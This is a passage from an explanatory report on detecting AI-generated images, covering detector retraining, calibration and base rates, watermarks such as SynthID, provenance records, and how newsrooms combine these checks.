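The ResNet50 design dates from 2019, but after retraining it came within 2.3 points of AIDE, which has 38 times as many weights. The published version did poorly mostly because its training data was old. The larger gap is between the last two columns. AIGI-26 uses the same 26 generators for its training and test images, while DailyBench uses other generators and differently prepared pictures, and no detector reached 70% on it.

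Some of the retrained detectors failed on DailyBench because they labeled photographs as generated. UnivFD detected 92% of the generated images but correctly identified only 14% of the photographs as real. This reversed the sink pattern, in which detectors label unfamiliar images as real, perhaps because the photographs in DailyBench differed from those in the new training set.

MAFDNet, which Ding and colleagues designed, is the newest small CNN here that combines pixel and frequency data. It works in four steps:

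1. It stacks the colour image with the outputs of fixed formulas: high-pass filters, the difference from a local average, the difference from a copy that the program has shrunk and enlarged again, and the differences between colour channels.
2. A CNN with four stages processes the stack. From each stage, the network keeps the mean and the spread of every filter's responses.
3. A second branch computes the Fourier transform of the picture, reduced to 128 pixels on its longer side. It averages the strength of the waves, and the change in their position from one frequency to the next, over 16 rings and four directions.
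4. A small classifier combines both branches.

The frequency branch alone was 70.6% accurate, the pixel branch alone 80.9%, and the two together 88.5%. Reducing the images to 128 pixels may partly explain the frequency branch's lower accuracy, since it discards most of the highest frequencies, where upsampling traces are often strongest. The whole network has about a million weights, and larger versions did slightly worse.

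Jiang and colleagues retrained detectors on images from a single recent generator, Qwen-Image. On fully generated DailyBench images, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 89.0% for NPR and from 76.5% to 92.6% for DINO-Det. On eight collections of pictures from the web, the retrained detectors averaged only 55% and 72%, respectively. No retrained detector exceeded 57% accuracy on locally edited photographs, so training on new, fully generated images did not make them reliable at detecting edits.

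### Features from large pretrained models

Ojha and colleagues proposed a detector, now usually called UnivFD, that extracts image features with CLIP without training it to separate real from generated images. The simplest version compares a new picture's features with those of labelled examples and assigns the label of the nearest one. This raised accuracy by 25.9 percentage points over the previous best detector on images from diffusion models and other unfamiliar generators.

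UnivFD takes neither a spectrum nor a residual as input, although its features may still reflect fine detail. It needs few training examples. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) trained detectors on 2,000 real and 2,000 generated images. UnivFD was then 87% accurate over 11 sets of generated images, compared with 61% to 62% for the CNN-based F3Net, NPR and SAFE.

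That advantage depends on which pretrained model supplies the features. On eight test sets with images from recent generators, Xu and colleagues measured a mean AUC of 0.44 for UnivFD as published, which is worse than guessing. They then trained a single linear layer on the frozen features of MoE-ViE, a much newer vision-language model. The generated training images came only from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, yet this detector's mean AUC on the recent sets was 0.91.

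Xu and colleagues tested a way to detect AI-generated images without training on labelled pictures. They subtracted the features of the sentence "a real image" from those of "an AI-generated image" and scored each picture by how far its features pointed in that direction. The mean AUC over 24 test sets was 0.56 with an older version of CLIP, and 0.94 and 0.96 with two newer models. They think the newer models may have been pretrained on more AI-generated images. If so, frozen features don't solve the problem of new generators, because they depend on which pictures were on the web when the model was trained.

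They developed this idea into a detector called SaySee, which uses many pairs of descriptions and corrects for format with real photographs. Its mean AUC on the recent sets was 0.96, against at most 0.90 for the 11 trained detectors they compared. On MLLMGenSet, SaySee ranked images well, with an AUC of 0.88, but its balanced accuracy at the fixed threshold was 59%. Xu and colleagues also found that MoE-ViE's features separate compressed and uncompressed images almost perfectly, so a classifier trained on such features can learn file format instead of authenticity.

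Detectors that need no labelled examples can also rank photographs as more likely to be fake than generated images. Zhou and Wang tested one that adds slight noise to a picture and measures how much its pretrained features change, assuming that generated images change more. At one noise level, the AUC was 0.93 for BigGAN but 0.41 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose images changed less than photographs. With weaker noise, the reversal did not occur for any of the seven generators tested. An operator would have needed labelled images from Stable Diffusion to discover the reversal.

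### Training on many generators

Training on images from many generators makes it harder for a network to rely on any one trace. In the NTIRE 2026 challenge, Gushchin and colleagues gave teams training images from 20 openly available generators. They kept the commercial generators and most of the best open ones for validation and testing, so detectors had to generalise to some extent to score well.

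The Shallow Real team trained a large DINOv3 vision model on this set and on Community Forensics, an older collection covering thousands of generators. The model ranked undistorted images almost perfectly, although the test included generators released after that collection. The winning team's slightly higher AUC is weaker evidence of generalization to new generators, because that team had also bought images from commercial systems such as GPT-Image and Nano Banana Pro. All the leading entries used large pretrained models, so the challenge does not show that a small CNN would gain as much from the same data.

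*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares detectors trained on the same images. The first column of results covers 33 generators, and the second covers the 14 of them that appeared after December 2024.

| Detector | AUC, all 33 | AUC, the 14 newest |
|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 0.822 | 0.825 |
| RINE | 0.856 | 0.837 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.915 | 0.856 |
| B-Free | 0.916 | 0.888 |
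| FOX, the paper's own detector | 0.961 | 0.934 |

SPAI had the lowest scores, but it was the only detector whose scores did not fall on the newest generators. It learns the spectrum of real photographs by reconstructing missing frequencies, which avoids some of the asymmetry that Ojha and colleagues described. However, it caught only 14% of the text-heavy fakes in TextRich.

### Patches and matched pairs

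Patch-wise training keeps plain pixels as input but limits how much of the picture a network can use at once. In *Look Closer*, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on small labelled crops, computing a separate error for each crop and averaging the scores only when judging the whole picture.

Computing the training error separately for each crop makes the network keep learning from the crops it gets wrong. Suppose two crops of a generated image have raw scores of 6 and −2, where positive means fake. Their average score of 2 gives a 0.88 probability that the image is fake and a training error of 0.13. When the errors are computed separately, the second crop has an error of 2.13, and the average error is 1.06.

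For networks trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, this raised average accuracy on GenImage from 75.1% to 95.4% for a ResNet50 and from 79.4% to 95.2% for an Xception. On Midjourney images, the ResNet50's accuracy rose from 61% to 96%. These gains are probably overstated, because Zhang and colleagues report choosing the ResNet50's checkpoint, the saved state of the network, by its average accuracy on the test images. For an Xception tested on Chameleon, choosing the checkpoint this way gave 71.3% instead of 68.0%. GenImage's generators are also several years old, so these results don't show how well the networks would detect images from 2026 generators.

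Training on matched pairs of real and generated images removes differences unrelated to generation. B-Free and DDA train a detector to distinguish real photographs from near copies made by passing those photographs through a generative model. DDA also saves each copy at the JPEG quality of its original. The detector then cannot infer the label from an image's subject, size or format, and its input is still the image's pixels.

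In the format test by Xu and colleagues, swapping the versions of real and generated images changed the AUC of B-Free by 0.08 and that of DDA by 0.07, much less than for NPR. The two detectors still had mean AUCs of only 0.67 and 0.79 on recent generators. Xu and colleagues point out that the copies carry traces of the model that made them, and that the detector learns these traces. The inpainting results for DDA fit this explanation, since its accuracy fell sharply once the autoencoder's trace was confined to the edited region.

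### How often to retrain

A news verification desk usually runs its detector with a fixed threshold and has no labelled images from future generators. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) studies this situation for artworks and identifies missed AI-generated images as the main risk, because the detector still appears reliable on the generators it was trained on. An operator can notice the drop in detection only by regularly testing the detector on fresh images from new generators, along with photographs saved through the same steps.

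An update may not need much training data, since a few hundred pictures per generator in AIGI-26 were enough to raise the ResNet50 from near chance to 85%. The retrained model scored 66% on DailyBench, however, so it would probably need another update soon. Each update needs recent photographs as well as recent fakes, or the detector may start to flag genuine pictures, as the retrained UnivFD did.

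## From a detector's score to a judgement about a post

Even a newly retrained detector only gives each picture a score, and someone still has to decide whether to publish, remove or investigate the post. The weight that score deserves depends on how common generated images are among the pictures being checked, and on other evidence about the picture and its caption.

### How often a flag is right

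Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a true negative rate of 0.95, and a fact-checker runs it on 1,000 images. If 200 of them are generated, the detector flags 180 of those and 40 of the 800 real ones, so 82% of its flags are right. If only 20 are generated, it flags 18 of them and 49 of the 980 real ones, so only 27% of its flags are right. The last row of the table has the same mix of generated and real images as the first, but recompression has cut the true positive rate to 0.50.

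| Images | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right | Generated images among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% generated | 180 | 40 | 82% | 20 of 780 |
| 2% generated | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2 of 933 |
| 20% generated, recompressed | 100 | 40 | 71% | 100 of 860 |

Recompression does the most harm among the unflagged pictures, where the share that is generated rises from one in 39 to about one in nine. The row assumes that the detector flags real photographs as often as before. Some detectors flag far more of them after sharing, which would also lower the 71%.

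The same arithmetic is quicker with odds. The detector flags 90% of generated images and 5% of real ones, so a flag makes the odds that a picture is generated 18 times higher. Odds of 1 to 4 become 18 to 4, a probability of 82%, and odds of 1 to 49 become 18 to 49, or 27%. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11. After recompression, a flag multiplies the odds by 10 and a pass multiplies them by 0.53, so a pass only roughly halves them.

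The first row resembles the situation at a fact-checking desk. AI-generated content makes up nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks, although that share includes video and covers only claims that its staff chose to examine. A platform that scans every upload probably receives a smaller share of fakes, so a detector that is useful at the desk could produce mostly false alarms on the platform.

### Calibration and thresholds

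A score is a probability only if the detector is calibrated. Of the images that a calibrated detector scores at 0.7, about 70% are generated. Developers usually train detectors on equal numbers of real and generated images, so the scores are based on the assumption that half of all pictures are generated.

Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, derive a correction from Bayes' theorem. If f(x) is the logarithm of the odds that the detector gives to image x, the corrected value is

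f(x) + ln(p_new(x) / p_train(x)) + ln(π_new(1 − π_train) / (π_train(1 − π_new)))

Here p is how likely image x is among generated images, in training or in use, and π is the share of images that are generated. The formula assumes that real photographs look the same in training and in use.

The last term corrects for the base rate. If half of the pictures are generated, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a picture is generated. If 20% are generated, the odds fall to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. If 2% are generated, the probability is 16%.

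The middle term covers generators that were not in the training data, and nobody can compute it exactly. Yang and colleagues assume that it is roughly the same for all images from a new generator, so they correct for it by adding one number to every score. They estimate this number from 100 test images, using either the images' labels or only the distribution of their scores. The table shows accuracy on GenImage for two older designs trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

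| Detector | Test generator | Uncorrected | Corrected with labels | Corrected without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 of Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Midjourney | 55.1% | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| ResNet50 of Wang, Zhang and colleagues | BigGAN | 50.0% | 49.1% | 38.1% |
| DCT detector of Frank and colleagues | Midjourney | 61.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| DCT detector of Frank and colleagues | VQDM, a diffusion model | 49.9% | 49.4% | 34.9% |

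On Midjourney images, both detectors had ranked pictures fairly well, but their thresholds were in the wrong place. On BigGAN and VQDM images, the scores of real and generated pictures probably overlapped almost completely, and adding the same number to every score doesn't help because it leaves their order unchanged. The version of the correction that uses no labels looks for a gap between two groups of scores, which may explain why it did worse than guessing on those images. A newsroom also seldom knows which generator made a picture, so a correction that suits one post may be wrong for the next.

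With calibrated probabilities, the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If an image has probability p of being generated, passing it does p × M harm on average, where M is the harm from missing a fake. Flagging it does (1 − p) × F harm on average, where F is the harm from a false alarm. Flagging is therefore less harmful when p is above F/(F + M). If a missed fake is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.2, and if a false alarm is nine times as harmful as a missed fake, it is 0.9.

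*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* suggests that news verification may accept more false alarms so that fewer synthetic images escape review, while a system that judges the authenticity of artworks may need to keep them rare. But a news desk needs different thresholds for different decisions. A low threshold is reasonable for sending a picture to a colleague, since a closer look takes little effort. Telling readers that a photograph is fake needs a high threshold because a mistake can damage an honest photographer.

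A tool with two thresholds can answer "unsure" when a score falls between them. Suppose the detector in the first row of the earlier table gives very high scores to 148 of its 220 flagged pictures, and 140 of those 148 are generated. Of the other 72, 40 are generated and 32 are real. If the tool answers "unsure" for those 72, its remaining flags are right 95% of the time instead of 82%, but staff have 72 pictures to check by other means.

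### Evidence that a detector does not use

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy from a reverse image search | The picture is older than the event in the caption, or an unedited version exists | Everything, if the search finds no copy |
| Match with other pictures of the place | The scene is where the caption puts it | The date, and small edits |
| Embedded watermark | Someone made or edited the file with a tool that adds the mark | The origin of files without a mark, and whether an edit changed the meaning |
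| Signed provenance data | Which camera or program produced the file, and which recorded edits followed | The truth of the caption, and the origin of files without such data |

An earlier copy of a picture can settle a case without any probabilities. If a search finds the crash photograph on a page from 2009, the photograph cannot show the wreck of a flight that disappeared in 2014, whatever a detector's score. An earlier copy can rule out a claimed date but cannot confirm one, because it gives only the latest date the picture could have been taken.

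The journalist also has to open the matching pages rather than rely on the AI summary above the search results. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes searches using screenshots from misleading videos that the charity had already checked. For at least ten of the clips, the summary was false or misleading.

Location checks compare a scene with other images of the same place. In 2026, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter false claims that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Users on X then posted a result from Hive, a commercial detector, that gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, and some took this as proof of his death. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) report in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, a NewsGuard audit,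 that other footage from the café confirmed the video was authentic. They think a filter or light edit that blurred the background misled the detector.

Signed provenance data, unlike a detector, records a picture's history from the start. Under the main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a camera attaches a cryptographically protected record to each file, and editing programs add their changes to it. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton report based on a workshop with journalists and technologists, describes one news organisation's attempt to use the standard. The organisation's import software at first deleted the records, and its publishing system still removes them before readers see the photographs.

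Social media platforms also regularly strip such data. Some photographers in dangerous places use cameras that don't record it, because it could reveal their location to a hostile government. For now, a missing record is almost no help in judging whether a picture is genuine.

Even an intact provenance record doesn't show whether a photograph's caption is true. Schellmann and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school. The record could show which camera took the picture, but New York Times reporters had to consult experts about whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile.

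### Watermarks and the SynthID Detector

Google's SynthID Detector looks for a watermark, not for uneven grain, compression patterns or upsampling traces. Google's image tools add this watermark to every picture they make or edit. People cannot see it, but a program can find it, often even after someone has cropped or compressed the picture. On October 7, 2026, Google opened the detector to the public on its own website. According to *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026), the detector recognises only images from the tools of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao.

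Finding a watermark is strong evidence that an image was generated, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is real. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of generated images carry a readable mark and that the detector wrongly finds one in 1 of every 1,000 real photographs. Among 1,000 images, 200 of them generated, it would find the mark in 60 generated images and about one real one, so nearly every positive result would be right. But 140 of the 939 images without a detected mark would also be generated, so a negative result would lower the probability that an image was generated only from 20% to 15%.

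Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, makes the same point about clean results and adds that Google bars bulk queries. A desk can therefore use the site to check single pictures but not to screen a feed.

The method had a clear success in July 2026, when a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, went viral. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture, and the mark had survived screenshots on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. McConnell's office released an authentic photograph a few days later (Schellmann and Kshirsagar 2026, *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*).

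Full Fact (2026) found that, in its first weeks, the public detector labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who had posted them denied this. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The evidence that the pictures were real is largely those denials, and someone may have used an AI editing feature without thinking it worth mentioning. Either way, the label was a poor guide for readers, because "edited" could mean that AI had brightened the sky or added a crowd that was never there.

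Errors can also arise when people consult the watermark reader through a chatbot. Before the website opened, most people had to upload a picture to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and ask about it. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how its reporters did this in January with a picture the White House had posted of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Gemini first answered that SynthID markers showed editing with Google's AI, and The Intercept published a story on that basis. When the reporters asked again, Gemini called the picture authentic. Its third answer, which did cite SynthID, was that Google's AI had not made the picture.

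The story held up because the reporters had evidence besides the watermark. A cabinet member had posted the same scene less than an hour earlier, with Levy Armstrong looking composed. Her lawyer, who was there, told the reporters that she had not cried, and the White House did not dispute that the picture was doctored.

In July, the fact-checking site Lead Stories traced one such fault. In *Warning*, Schenk (2026) ran four chats with real and generated files in different orders, and in each chat Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when he asked about the second. Google fixed the fault that month. Novak found a different fault in October. He had used Gemini to make a picture of Donald Trump, the politician Ken Paxton and a McDonald's mascot, and Gemini described it as a real photograph with only the mascot added.

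General chatbots can also answer confidently without any watermark result. RNZ (2025) reported that Google's AI search mode called a fabricated picture of a fugitive Philippine politician authentic. Fact-checkers from the news agency AFP traced the picture to the person who had made it.

### Forensic classifiers in newsrooms

Blachez and colleagues tested five commercial classifiers on 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war, from sources such as Reuters and the Associated Press. They also used AI tools to make two altered copies of each picture. One had better lighting and a blurred background, and the other had its meaning changed, for example by showing a missile hitting a ship. A score of 50% or more counted as a flag. The table gives the number of flagged pictures out of 15.

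| Tool | Authentic | Lightly edited | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

(For Hive, the audit gives both nine pictures and 73.33%, which would be 11.)

Hive and Sightengine raised no false alarms but missed the most pictures with a changed meaning, much as they missed small edits in the inpainting test. By contrast, if 200 of 1,000 war pictures had a changed meaning, ScamAI would correctly flag 160 pictures and wrongly flag 320 at its rates in this test. But fifteen photographs are too few to rank the tools firmly. A tool that wrongly flags 18% of such photographs would still flag none of the 15 about one time in 20.

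It is not obvious whether a detector should flag the lightly edited pictures. An AI tool changed the files, but a caption that was true of the original is still true of the brighter copy. The detectors disagreed on 35 of the 45 pictures, which Blachez and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of an agreed definition of AI-generated content. ZeroGPT's chief executive told them that news images from war zones often have high contrast and blur, which, like compression, can cause false flags.

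A classifier was more useful in Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (December 2, 2026), where other evidence supported its score. The fact check examines a picture of an airport security officer in a face-covering veil. Hive gave a 99.2% probability of AI generation, and OpenAI's verification tool found a SynthID watermark. The picture also contained an illegible badge and a sign with a missing word, and it showed a security officer in an area where border officers normally work. Hive gave the authentic Netanyahu video 96.9%, so its score alone could not have separated the two cases.

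Some newsrooms publish fakes because nobody runs these checks in time. Full Fact's *'Afghanistan earthquake' images used by major UK media outlets* reports that several British outlets used pictures that were probably AI-generated. The Times and the Sun later removed theirs without telling readers.

### Published guidance for journalists

The guidance consistently recommends using a detector as one check among several. Emmanuelle Saliba, who works for the detection company GetReal, calls its product one "layer of confirmation" in CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025). Chen, a co-author of the Princeton report, advises newsrooms to use different tools at different stages and to check where a file came from separately from whether it shows what the caption claims.

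Several checks are more useful than one only if they don't all make the same mistakes. In the example where 2% of images are generated, one flag raises the probability that an image is generated to 27%. A second flag from an equally good but independent check raises it to 87%. If the second detector makes its mistakes on the same compressed photographs as the first, the probability stays near 27%. The online checking tool ImageWhisperer applies this idea by changing its verdict only when another independent check agrees.

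The tool once labelled a composite of a real man and the real Eiffel Tower "authentic", according to ImageWhisperer's *The Hydra Problem*. Neither part came from a generator, so only a network that looks for pasted regions, or a search for the original photographs, could have helped.

Edits can also be tiny. In *When seeing is no longer believing*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports a warning from the verification specialist Henk van Ess about photographs in which AI has changed one detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. Van Ess thinks journalists who rely only on a detector, or only on traditional detective work, will probably fail.

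Guidance on how a tool should report its result is less settled. Reporters at the Princeton workshop found a 70% confidence rating unhelpful because they couldn't explain it to readers and wanted to know whether a picture was authentic. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) adds that a result of "30 percent artificial" does not show which part of a picture someone changed, or whether the change matters. A plain yes or no would be easier to use but would hide the thresholds and base rates that determine how often the answer is wrong. A tool that could answer "unsure" and map the suspicious region would address both complaints better than a percentage does.

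WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, has proposed a benchmark that would judge detection tools on their accuracy, whether people can understand and afford them, and whether they work across languages and regions.

Time pressure makes all this advice harder to follow. According to the reporting guide from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, traditional fact-checking takes hours or days, while producing a fake takes minutes. A detector's answer is tempting because it arrives in seconds. CJR describes a 2024 experiment at the University of Mississippi in which journalists sometimes relied too much on detection tools, especially when the result matched their first impression or their other checks had been inconclusive.
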